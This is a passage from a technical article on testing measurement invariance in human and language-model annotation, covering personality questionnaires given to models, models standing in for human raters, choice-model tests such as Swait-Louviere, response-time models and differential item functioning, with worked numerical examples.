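The order of the tests also matters. The underlying response has no unit, so analysts often set the standard deviation of its error to 1 in each session. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both sessions but the hurried annotators' errors are twice as large. Setting the standard deviation of those errors to 1 halves the hurried session's loading to 0.4 and also halves the distances between its thresholds. An analyst who tests the loadings first will compare 0.8 with 0.4 and wrongly conclude that the loading has changed.

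If the analyst makes the thresholds equal first, they give both sessions a common scale. The model can then let the size of the error differ between sessions, and it will recover a loading of 0.8 in both. *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory*, which compared German men and women, used this order. But some software still starts with the loadings. *AI literacy for self-regulated learning among pre-service teachers*, from August 2026, followed the software's order and cautioned that it isn't universal. Readers of a published test therefore have to check which order the researchers used.

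In simulations, *Does strict invariance matter?* found that the scalar model was good enough for comparing latent averages when items had several ordered categories. When items had only two, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", it produced biased estimates and too many false alarms unless the error variances were also equal or the analyst allowed for the ones that differed.

### Personality questionnaires given to language models

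Configural failure is easiest to see in research that gives human questionnaires to language models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a questionnaire containing opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They reversed the scores for statements like the second, then subtracted each respondent's average on those from their average on the rest. Someone who answers consistently gets about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with every statement gets 4. A sample of about a million people averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5.

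They then had each language model answer a second questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers to it group into five personality traits, but the language models' answers didn't show this structure. Even so, the answers looked reliable by a standard measure, Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. The table shows results averaged over the five traits, from an analysis that treats each trait as a single factor. It covers the runs in which the language model saw its own earlier answers.

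| Respondent | Alpha | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 |
| People | .87 | .79 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha and by far the worst fit. GPT-4's answers fit about as well as people's do. When each trait is split into three parts, people's answers fit much better (.90), but GPT-4's fit drops to .55. Since no model of human personality fitted the language models' answers, Sühr and colleagues couldn't compare loadings or intercepts.

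These systems are old, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found the same problem in 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models. They separated a respondent's trait from a bias towards one end of the scale:

$$\text{trait} = \text{midpoint} + \frac{\text{forward} - \text{reverse}}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{\text{forward} + \text{reverse}}{2} - \text{midpoint}$$

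"Forward" is the average answer to statements that describe the trait, and "reverse" is the average answer to statements that describe its opposite. If answers range from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.2 on statements about being anxious and 3.4 on statements about being calm has a trait score of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8.

People who agree more with the forward statements agree less with the reverse ones, with a correlation between −.69 and −.82, depending on the trait. Across language models, the correlation was between +.61 and +.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. These are shares of the differences between respondents, so the models' share would also be high if developers had trained all the models to have much the same personality, and it doesn't prove that an individual model has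 no stable traits.

The bias also explains the high alphas. When nearly all the statements pointed in the same direction, alpha for the language models was between .85 and .96. When about half were reversed, it fell to around zero or below. The strongest models were less biased than the rest, but most were still more biased than the average person.

*MindShift* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the MMPI, a clinical personality test. When a prompt gave large models a strong personality, their scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time, and alpha was about as high as for people. But the models may just have been following the prompt, and Meyer and colleagues' results show why alpha can't settle the question. High alpha is weak evidence of invariance in people too. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of fifteen widely used psychological measures. Nearly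 all were internally consistent, but only one showed good evidence of invariance.

Human-like averages don't establish much either. In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues point out that people's average scores are often near the middle of the scale. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the forward statements and 2 on the reversed ones, so its average is 3, the middle of the scale.

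Configural failure may come from the questionnaires rather than the models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that inferred models' values from text they wrote freely and largely recovered the structure that psychologists expect from people. So configural failure shows that the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but a better instrument might still produce scores that are.

### When models stand in for human raters

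Replacing human annotators with a language model changes the context, so a developer can use the same three models to test whether the ratings remain comparable. Recent results suggest that the factor structure often carries over to simulated people, but that the loadings and intercepts carry over less reliably.

Cipriani and colleagues also compared their simulated respondents with the 331 real people whose ages and genders they had copied. CFI was .953 for the configural model, .937 with equal loadings and .906 with equal intercepts. The structure was the same, but CFI fell by .016 and then .031, which rules out a comparison of averages. Real and simulated scores for matched individuals correlated at only .20 to .34, which is unsurprising because the language model was given nothing about them except age and gender. Results varied by questionnaire. A questionnaire about climate change failed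 at the configural stage, while two that Cipriani and colleagues had developed on simulated answers kept nearly equal intercepts.

Giving the language model more information doesn't necessarily fix the loadings. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models detailed survey data about real people and had them answer personality questions as those people. They used a network method, in which loadings play a similar role to those in a factor model. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the five human traits whatever information it received. But no model had the same loadings as people. The loadings differed significantly for more than half of the questions, and were often stronger for the simulated people. If a model's ratings of AI answers had the same flaw, they would exaggerate the differences people see between good and bad answers.

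To compare human and model averages, Lin requires at least equal intercepts, or equal thresholds for ordered categories. Agreement between two language models can't replace this test. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about the behaviour of AI systems and compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of what they actually wrote. All five scales had alphas of at least .93, but on average the self-descriptions correlated at only .09 with human ratings. For responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models and .18 with ratings by people. With 25 models, that difference is only suggestive, but a developer who checked one model only against others would have missed it.

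The test requires people and the language model to rate the same answers, and it works better if some criteria are reversed. For example, one item can ask how complete an answer is and another how much it leaves out. A rater who gives high scores to both is responding to the scale rather than the answer. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, keeping the wording and reversing the rating scale for half of the items, but nobody has tested whether that works.

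## Testing choices between two options: changed weights or more noise

Developers mostly train reward models on choices between two answers, so a tester usually has to examine choices as well as ratings. An annotator who becomes harsher still makes the same choices, because the harshness lowers their opinion of both answers and cancels out. But a tester can't tell from choices whether an annotator has become less consistent or their preferences have become weaker, because both changes produce the same data.

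### The parts of a choice

The tester first describes each answer by features that don't depend on the annotators' choices, such as an expert's score for accuracy and a word count. For a choice between answer A on the left and answer B on the right, the model is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{noise scale} \times \text{sum of (weight} \times \text{feature difference)} + \text{side bias}\big)$$

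This extends the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the same logistic function to a difference in scores. Here the difference is a weighted sum of feature differences (A's value minus B's). Each weight measures how much annotators care about one unit of a feature, and the side bias measures how strongly they favor the answer on the left, regardless of its content.

| Part of the model | What the tester asks about the two sessions | Closest level of invariance for ratings |
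|---|---|---|
| Features and decision rule | Do annotators judge the same things and combine them in the same way? | Configural |
| Weights | Does each feature count as much as before, relative to the others? | Metric |
| Side bias | Do annotators lean to one side equally strongly? | Scalar |
| Noise scale | Are annotators equally consistent? | Equal error variances |

This test is only loosely equivalent to metric invariance. Metric invariance requires a rating model's loadings to be equal across contexts, but preferences in a choice model are the same if the weights keep the same proportions.

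The tester should include the side bias in the model even after randomising which answer appears on the left. Suppose the weighted sum favours one answer by 1.0, so annotators with no side bias pick it 73% of the time. Annotators with a side bias of 1.5 towards the left pick it 92% of the time when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right, which averages 65%. A tester who leaves out the side bias will conclude that the noise scale has fallen by more than a third. Once the model includes it, a difference in side bias has little effect on a comparison of weights.

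### Same preferences with more noise, or different preferences

Choices reveal only the product of the noise scale and each weight. If an analyst doubles every weight and halves the noise scale, the model predicts the same choices. Analysts therefore usually set the noise scale to 1 and report the products as if they were the weights. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) warn in *Discrete choice models* that this practice can make a difference in consistency look like a difference in preferences.

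Suppose the fitted weights in the hypothetical study without a time limit are 2.0 for each point of accuracy and 0.5 for each hundred words of length. The table shows two possible results for the timed session. Its last column gives the chance that annotators choose an answer that is one point more accurate than the other answer but 200 words shorter.

| Session | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Extra words that offset one point of accuracy | Weighted sum | Chance of choosing the accurate answer |
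|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed | 2.0 | 0.5 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Timed, same preferences with more noise | 1.0 | 0.25 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Timed, changed preferences | 1.0 | 0.75 | 133 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

When both weights halve, annotators trade accuracy against length exactly as before, and most still choose the accurate answer. A change in the noise scale alone can explain this. When the weights instead go from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.0 and 0.75, preferences have changed and the majority reverses. The noise scale cannot explain this second case, because changing it would have to halve one weight and raise the other by half.

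### The Swait-Louviere test

Fitted weights always differ a little by chance, so the tester needs to know whether they are further out of proportion than chance would explain. Choice modellers use a test that Swait and Louviere published in 1993. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?*, describe the steps:

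1. Fit a separate model to each session and add the two log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the observed choices, and values closer to zero are better.
2. Fit one model to both sessions with the same weights, but multiply the feature differences in the timed session by a relative noise scale. The analyst tries a range of values for this scale and keeps the one that fits best.
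3. Double the loss in log-likelihood between the two steps, and compare it with a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of free parameters that the pooled model gives up.
4. If the pooled model fits well enough, set the relative noise scale to 1 and test the further loss in the same way, with one degree of freedom.

With two features, the separate models have four weights and the pooled model has two weights and a relative scale, so step 3 has one degree of freedom. With ten features, it has nine (20 minus 11). Giving each session its own side bias in both models doesn't change the degrees of freedom.

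A small example dataset has two kinds of answer pairs: equally long answers where one is a point more accurate, and equally accurate answers where one is 200 words longer. Annotators make 200 choices for each kind of pair in each session and have no side bias.

| | Same preferences with more noise | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed choices of the more accurate answer | 176 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
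| Untimed choices of the longer answer | 146 of 200 | 146 of 200 |
| Timed choices of the more accurate answer | 146 of 200 | 146 of 200 |
| Timed choices of the longer answer | 124 of 200 | 164 of 200 |
| Log-likelihood of the separate models | −439.5 | −401.0 |
| Log-likelihood with shared weights and a free relative scale | −439.5 | −409.7 |
| Log-likelihood with shared weights and equal scales | −449.6 | −410.6 |

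With one degree of freedom, a chi-square above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the case with more noise, the step 3 statistic is almost zero, so the weights have kept their proportions. The step 4 statistic is 20.2, so the annotators have become less consistent. In the case with changed preferences, the step 3 statistic is 17.4 and the tester stops there.

Without the free scale, an analyst would compare the separate models directly with the last model, get 20.2 in one case and 19.3 in the other, and be unable to tell that the causes were different. Methods that test only whether two sets of choices have the same distribution can't distinguish the causes either. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) provides such a test, which needs almost no assumptions about how people choose. It's a useful first check, but a tester who finds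 a difference still has to find out whether the weights changed.

As with ratings, one annotator's choices aren't independent, so the tester should get the threshold by resampling whole annotators.

### How the test works in practice

Jin and colleagues used the test to study question layout. They asked Beijing residents to choose between driving, taking a taxi, using public transport and sharing a vehicle. Some questions used the name of each option as a column heading, while others put it in a row of the table below a heading such as "Option 1". They also varied how they generated the options, which made four types of question. The test found no significant difference in the weights across the four types, but it did find one in the noise scales, with a statistic of 12.8 against a threshold of 7.82. The question format therefore affected how consistently people chose but had no detectable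 effect on what they wanted.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the weights are identical, though. The analysis covered only 198 people, who each answered just three questions of each type. In a separate analysis, Jin and colleagues found that people were willing to pay slightly more when the names were headings. Willingness to pay is one weight divided by another, so the noise scale cancels out. The layout may therefore have had a small effect on preferences that the test didn't detect.

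The order of the steps matters because a relative noise scale means little when the weights have changed. In the changed-preferences example, the scale appears to have halved when judged by the accuracy weights, but to have risen by half when judged by the length weights. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports this problem in a comparison of choices in South Africa and Zimbabwe. Preferences differed between the countries, with a chi-square of 44.47, so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and modelled each country's data separately.

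Contexts can also differ in who answers. Saloniki, Malley and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, asked 500 people in interviews and 1,001 people online about quality of life in social care. Respondents picked the best and worst items from lists of eight, and the model included a term for each item's position in the list, similar to a term for side bias. The test supported pooling the two surveys as long as the model allowed their noise scales to differ, but 15 of 30 individual weights differed significantly. The online group was much better educated, and after the researchers controlled for such differences, only 5 of the 30 weights differed. Chance would produce one or two, so a small effect of the survey method may remain. Having the same annotators work in both contexts avoids most of this uncertainty.

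The tester can also compare parts of a single session. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* describes a survey with three consecutive modules. The researchers let the noise scale differ between modules and tested whether preferences stayed the same. A fall in the scale towards the end suggests fatigue. An annotation team could compare the first and last thirds of a shift in this way before blaming new instructions for noisier choices.

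Davis and colleagues warn that the pooled model can make random choices look like stable preferences. Suppose the hurried annotators click at random, so both of their fitted weights are about zero. A relative noise scale of zero turns 2.0 and 0.5 into 0 and 0, so the pooled model fits perfectly and the analyst concludes that preferences are the same in both sessions, although the timed session contains no information about preferences. Davis and colleagues confirmed the problem in 5,000 simulated datasets. They recommend reporting the noise scale for every group, along with the weights after rescaling, so that readers can see when a group's weights are indistinguishable from zero.

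### What the test can't separate

The test is impossible with a single feature. If the tester has recorded only accuracy, the separate models have two weights between them, and the pooled model has one weight and a relative scale. Both have two parameters, so the pooled model will fit as well as the separate models whatever the time limit did. For the same reason, the fall from 69% to 60% for one pair of answers in the hypothetical study could reflect either changed weights or more noise.

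If no features were recorded, a tester can instead give every answer its own score. If annotators compare ten answers to the same prompt in both sessions, each session has nine independent score differences. The separate models then have 18 parameters and the pooled model has 10, so the test has eight degrees of freedom. The answers should share a prompt because choices within prompts don't determine how rewards compare across prompts.

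Even when the test shows that the weights have changed, it doesn't show which one changed. Fitted weights of 1.0 and 0.75 fit at least two accounts of the timed session:

| Assumption | Relative noise scale | Accuracy weight after rescaling | Length weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators care about accuracy as much as before | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Annotators care about length as much as before | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

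On the first account, hurried annotators are noisier and care three times as much about length. On the second, they are more consistent and care much less about accuracy. The tester can choose between these accounts only by assuming that some weight stayed the same and using it as an anchor item. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, a comparison of Scotland and Sweden, made this assumption about the purpose of the research. The researchers chose that feature because its fitted weights didn't differ significantly between the countries. But each fitted weight is the product of an underlying weight and a noise scale, so if the scales differed, equal fitted weights would mean unequal underlying weights. Choosing the anchor this way also more or less guarantees that the estimated noise scales will be similar. It is safer to choose the anchor before looking at the data, for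 a reason based on the feature itself.

An omitted feature can also look like a change of weights. Suppose the time limit halves the noise scale, which should give fitted weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.25 for length. Hurried annotators also start to favour answers with headings, with a fitted weight of 1.0 per unit of headings, but the tester hasn't recorded headings. If every extra hundred words brings half a unit of headings, the fitted length weight includes their effect and rises from 0.25 to 0.75. These are the same fitted weights as in the changed-preferences example, even though annotators still trade accuracy against length as they did before. A tester who records headings can detect this, provided that some long answers have none.

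If the two contexts use different answers, the weights can differ even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. For example, if annotators have always liked headings, but long answers have headings in only one of the datasets, the length weights will differ between the datasets.

Omitted features also affect the noise scale. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that the error term includes people's individual preferences for features the model leaves out. A low noise scale may therefore mean that annotators are careless, or that they care about something nobody recorded. This also makes claims about differences between people hard to interpret. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports that some choice modellers argue that much of the apparent variation in people's weights is really variation in how randomly they choose.

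### Features that change direction between datasets

Choosing features by hand makes it easy to miss one, so Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found them automatically. They took seven public preference datasets and compared numerical representations of the two answers in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such representations into a few recognisable parts, then found up to 32 features per dataset. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They fitted a logistic model of the choices with an intercept and a control for length. The features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four active in any pair.

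To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of answers from each and had a language model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given feature. Several features were favored in some datasets and disfavored in others.

| Feature | People tend to prefer it in | People tend to reject it in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |
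| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing harmful requests | HH-RLHF | LMArena |

Reddit's data come from votes on forum replies, and LMArena's come from visitors to a public website who compare two models. For the other three datasets, researchers recruited people to judge AI answers. The largest effect on LMArena was that answers refusing a request won 31 percentage points less often. In the clearest cases, the winning answer was unsafe.

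More noise can shrink an estimated weight towards zero, but it can't reverse the weight's sign, because the noise scale is positive. Signs are therefore safer to compare across these datasets than sizes. A feature that moves choices by 10 points in one dataset and 5 in another may have the same underlying weight in both, with more noise in the second.

But a reversal can also come from an omitted feature. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Indifference to the environment probably doesn't explain this, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with most of the prompts. Annotators seem to have rejected irrelevant answers, and the effect appeared under sustainability because the model had no feature for relevance.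 A reward model could learn the same association and penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

The results from Movva and colleagues show that a developer who pools these datasets and fits one set of weights will average effects that have opposite signs. They don't show that anyone's preferences depend on context, because the people, prompts, answers and instructions all differ between the datasets, and Movva and colleagues stress that the effects are correlations.

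Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset contains from those it could measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, but the answers in PRISM differ mostly in style and in whether the AI model engages with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content and values. If the answers in one context never differ on a feature, the tester can't estimate that feature's weight there or compare it with the weight in another context.

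### What response times add

Response times give the tester a second piece of evidence about each choice, because people usually take longer when they like two options about equally. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard model of this called drift diffusion. A person accumulates evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The evidence drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations along the way. If the boundaries are at ½ and −½, and choices of the two answers count as 1 and −1, then

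$$\text{difference in reward} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

For a difference of 1, the average choice is 0.46 (73% minus 27%) and the average time is 0.23 in the model's units, which gives 1 again.

This can help to explain a fall in consistency. A time limit might weaken the drift, or it might make annotators settle for less evidence, which moves the boundaries closer together. The same model gives these predictions:

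| Session | Difference in reward | Distance to each boundary | Chance of choosing the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Timed, weaker drift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 |
| Timed, less evidence needed | 1.0 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 |

The choices are identical in the two timed rows, but annotators who settle for less evidence answer about four times as fast as those with a weaker drift.

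The tester must let the boundaries differ between sessions. Sun and colleagues fix them at ½ and attribute any difference to the weights, which is reasonable when the boundaries don't move. But in the last row, their formula would give a reward difference of 2.0, and the analyst would conclude that hurrying had doubled the strength of the preference.

A weaker drift is also ambiguous, because hurried annotators may care less about the difference between two answers or may take in less of what they read. Real response times also include reading time, which depends on the length of the answers, and a thirty-second limit cuts off the slowest responses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

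The paper tested its method on 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks. A small language model was given 16 choices from a group of people who weren't in its training data, and then predicted their other choices. It was right 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without them. In simulations, response times also helped with unfamiliar kinds of people, but they reduced accuracy for familiar ones, from 93.6% to 87.8% in the simpler of two models. The paper also proves that a particular simple kind of transformer can't adapt in this way from choices alone, though an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can still recover the products of weights and noise scale from them.

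### Whether annotators use the same decision rule

All of these comparisons assume that annotators in both contexts judge the same features and combine them by the same rule. If they don't, the weights describe different things. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two rules people might use to judge a sequence of actions. Under *partial return*, they add up the rewards within the sequence. Under *regret*, they judge how far the actions fell short of the best possible ones. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, even though it was a poor decision.

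Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 per coin and 50 for reaching its goal, which is five moves away. Two clips each show three moves.

| Clip | Rewards in the clip | Moves left to the goal | Value of the final position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away from the goal and collects two coins | −1 | 8 | 42 | 41 |
| Drives towards the goal | −3 | 2 | 48 | 45 |

The clip with the coins is better by 2 points under partial return, but the other clip is better by 4 under regret. Two annotators with the same reward function will therefore make opposite choices if one judges by partial return and the other by regret. An analyst who assumes both use partial return will conclude that one likes coins and the other dislikes them. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better in a game like this.

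Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether context can change the rule. They taught every participant the same reward function for the delivery game, so any difference between groups should come from how people turned rewards into choices. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three kinds of intervention. One displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. Another trained people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. The third changed only the question, from the control group's "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

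| Change of context | Target rule | People (intervention, control) | Shift towards the target rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | Significant |
| Displayed quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | Significant |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Significant |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Significant |
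| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | None |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Small but significant |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significant |

Displaying a number or training people clearly changed how they chose. The evidence that wording matters is weaker. Asking about immediate outcomes moved people slightly towards partial return, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. People in the control groups already tended to choose by regret, which left less room for a shift in that direction.

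A further experiment, with 10 people per group, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge paths by where the vehicle ended up, including any luck. It didn't shift them significantly towards that rule, but it did shift them towards regret. So a change of wording can affect the decision rule in ways its designers didn't intend.

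The groups were small, and each person made up to about 50 choices. The significance tests compared individual choices, but choices by the same person aren't independent, so the small effects of wording are less certain than their p-values suggest. Choices that fitted a rule more closely also didn't always yield better reward functions. Training people to use partial return improved the fit, but the resulting reward functions performed comparatively poorly, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a weakness of the rule itself.

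These results matter most for judgements of long conversations or of AI agents that take many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the rules effectively disappear for single answers. But annotators judging single answers can still switch between other kinds of rules. For instance, they might reject any answer with a factual error when they have time, but weigh errors against other qualities when they don't.

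### Whether one score per answer is enough

The choice model also assumes that each answer has a single score, whatever the alternatives. When people choose from larger sets, this implies *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. If annotators choose A twice as often as B, they should still do so after C is added. Experiments have found violations of this. For example, adding an option that is clearly worse than A can make A more popular.

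Pairs of answers can reveal violations too. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 62% of the time, the score differences are 1.0 and 0.5. A's score should then exceed C's by 1.5, which means annotators should prefer A to C 82% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates. When this happens within one session, the problem resembles a failure of configural invariance, and comparing weights between sessions means little. Pooled choices can also break the rule when annotators have different tastes, even if each annotator obeys it, so the tester should check for this before concluding that people choose inconsistently.

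Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, cite simulations in which the standard tests of this property often rejected data that satisfied it, even with extremely large samples, and often accepted data that violated it. They also prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Because a violation could occur in any subset of the options, a test meant to detect any violation needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. Going from 20 options to 40 would multiply the minimum number of choices by roughly a thousand.

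For a tester who cares only about pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of answers, so going from 20 to 40 merely doubles it. These figures are lower limits, and Seshadri and Ugander don't provide a test that reaches them. For very small samples, they suggest comparing the answers in a single cycle, such as A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. The score differences around the cycle should add up to zero. Their lower limit for this design doesn't grow with the number of answers, but the tester will miss any violation that involves other pairs, such as A with C.

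## Finding the individual items that behave differently across contexts

When the scalar model fails, or the weights in a choice model aren't proportional across contexts, the tester knows that something changed but not which items are responsible. If the cause is one badly written prompt out of a hundred, the developer can drop it, but if half of the prompts shifted, dropping them all would leave a different instrument. To find the affected items, the tester checks each item for differential item functioning (DIF).

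The standard methods come from educational testing, where analysts measure people and the test questions are the items. The closest equivalent for preference data treats prompts as the items and measures annotators' taste for thoroughness by their choices between thorough and brief answers. A prompt has differential item functioning (DIF) if annotators who like thoroughness equally choose differently on it with and without a time limit.

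### Matching annotators before comparing them

Suppose that in both the timed and untimed sessions, annotators with a weak taste for thoroughness pick a prompt's thorough answer 20% of the time, and those with a strong taste pick it 60% of the time. The untimed session has 20 annotators with a weak taste and 80 with a strong one, so they pick the thorough answer 52 times in 100. Hurrying changes what some people want, so the timed session has 80 with a weak taste and 20 with a strong one, and they pick it 28 times in 100. The odds of picking the thorough answer (how often annotators choose it divided by how often they don't) are therefore 2.8 times as high without the time limit. This difference reflects a real change in the annotators' preferences, not a fault in the prompt.

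The tester therefore compares only annotators with the same level of the trait. Nobody can observe the trait, so testers usually use the total score instead, which here is the number of prompts on which an annotator chose the thorough answer in that session. When there are many possible scores, the tester can group them. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), for example, sorts people into ten ability levels.

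Matching on a total score is never perfect, so DIF is a reason to examine a prompt but doesn't prove that the prompt is faulty. ETS, which developed much of this method for its own exams, gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few geometry questions. The total score mostly reflects algebra, so the geometry questions can show DIF just because the groups differ in geometry skill. Similarly, if ninety prompts ask for facts and ten ask for personal advice, the advice prompts may show DIF because hurried annotators stop preferring thorough advice but still prefer thorough factual answers.

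### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The simplest test compares the contexts within each matched group and pools the results. The table shows choices on one prompt, where X is the thorough answer. Each matched group has 50 judgements per session, all from different people.

| Annotators' total score | Session | Chose X | Chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Untimed | 20 | 30 |
| Low | Timed | 10 | 40 |
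| High | Untimed | 40 | 10 |
| High | Timed | 30 | 20 |

In each group, the tester multiplies the untimed choices of X by the timed choices of the other answer, then does the reverse, and divides both products by the group's 100 judgements. The common odds ratio is the sum of the first products over the sum of the reverse ones:

$$\frac{\dfrac{20 \times 40}{100} + \dfrac{40 \times 20}{100}}{\dfrac{30 \times 10}{100} + \dfrac{10 \times 30}{100}} = \frac{16}{6} = 2.67$$

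A value of 1 would mean no differential item functioning (DIF). A value of 2.67 means that if annotators without a time limit would split evenly between the two answers, matched annotators with one would choose X 27% of the time.

ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.3 here. The negative sign means that X did better in the untimed session. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual categories for the size of delta, regardless of sign. A delta below 1 is negligible, one from 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and anything higher is large. These limits correspond to odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89.

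This prompt's delta is well into the large category. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square is 8.5, above the threshold of 3.84, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But with only 200 judgements, the 95% interval for delta runs from about −0.8 to −3.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. If the same annotators work in both sessions, the tester should compute the interval by resampling whole annotators.

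An unflagged prompt may still behave differently across contexts. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that ETS's rule for flagging large differential item functioning often missed it, even in large samples.

### When the shift depends on the annotator

In the worked example, the time limit cuts the odds of choosing X by the same factor in both groups, which is called uniform DIF. Now suppose the high scorers' two rows are swapped, so they choose X 30 times without the limit and 40 times with it. The limit now makes low scorers less likely to choose X and high scorers more likely. This is non-uniform DIF, in which the size or direction of the shift depends on the level of the trait. The common odds ratio becomes 11/11 = 1, so the Mantel-Haenszel test detects no DIF, even though the time limit changed choices in both groups.

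Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The tester models the choice of X as

$$\text{log-odds of X} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{score} + b_2 \times \text{context} + b_3 \times \text{score} \times \text{context}$$

and fits three versions of it in order. Each version adds one term, and a gain in chi-square of more than 3.84 is significant.

| Terms in the model | Kind of DIF tested | Gain in the worked example | Gain with the high scorers reversed |
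|---|---|---|---|
| Score | None (baseline) | | |
| Score and context | Uniform | 9.7 | 0 |
| Score, context and their product | Non-uniform | 0 | 9.7 |

In the worked example, $b_2$ is −0.98, and multiplying it by 2.35 gives the same delta of −2.3. Regression also lets the tester use the score itself instead of sorting scores into a few groups.

The item-response version goes further and estimates the trait together with the properties of the prompts, instead of relying on a total score:

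$$\text{log-odds of X} = \text{slope} \times (\text{trait} - \text{difficulty})$$

A prompt's difficulty is the level of the trait at which an annotator is equally likely to choose either answer, and its slope measures how sharply choices change around that level. A prompt shows uniform differential item functioning (DIF) when only its difficulty differs between contexts. Lord's chi-square test, a common procedure, fits the model separately in each context, puts the two sets of estimates on a common scale, and tests whether each prompt's difficulty and slope are the same in both. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) used this test to compare students by race and gender, with a version of the model in which all slopes are equal.

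The same shift in difficulty has a bigger effect on a prompt with a steeper slope. Cichrová and colleagues show that, for uniform DIF, delta is −2.35 times the slope times the shift. For a shift of half a unit, the absolute value of delta is about 0.6 (negligible) if the slope is 0.5, and about 1.8 (large) if the slope is 1.5. Extended versions of the model also allow for inattention by capping the probability of choosing, for example, the thorough answer. This suits hurried annotators who sometimes click at random, because even those who love thoroughness might choose the thorough answer no more than 90% of the time.

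### Which items to hold fixed

All of these methods compare each item with the others, so the tester must assume that something stayed the same. For each of four prompts, the table shows how an average annotator's log-odds of choosing the thorough answer change under the time limit.

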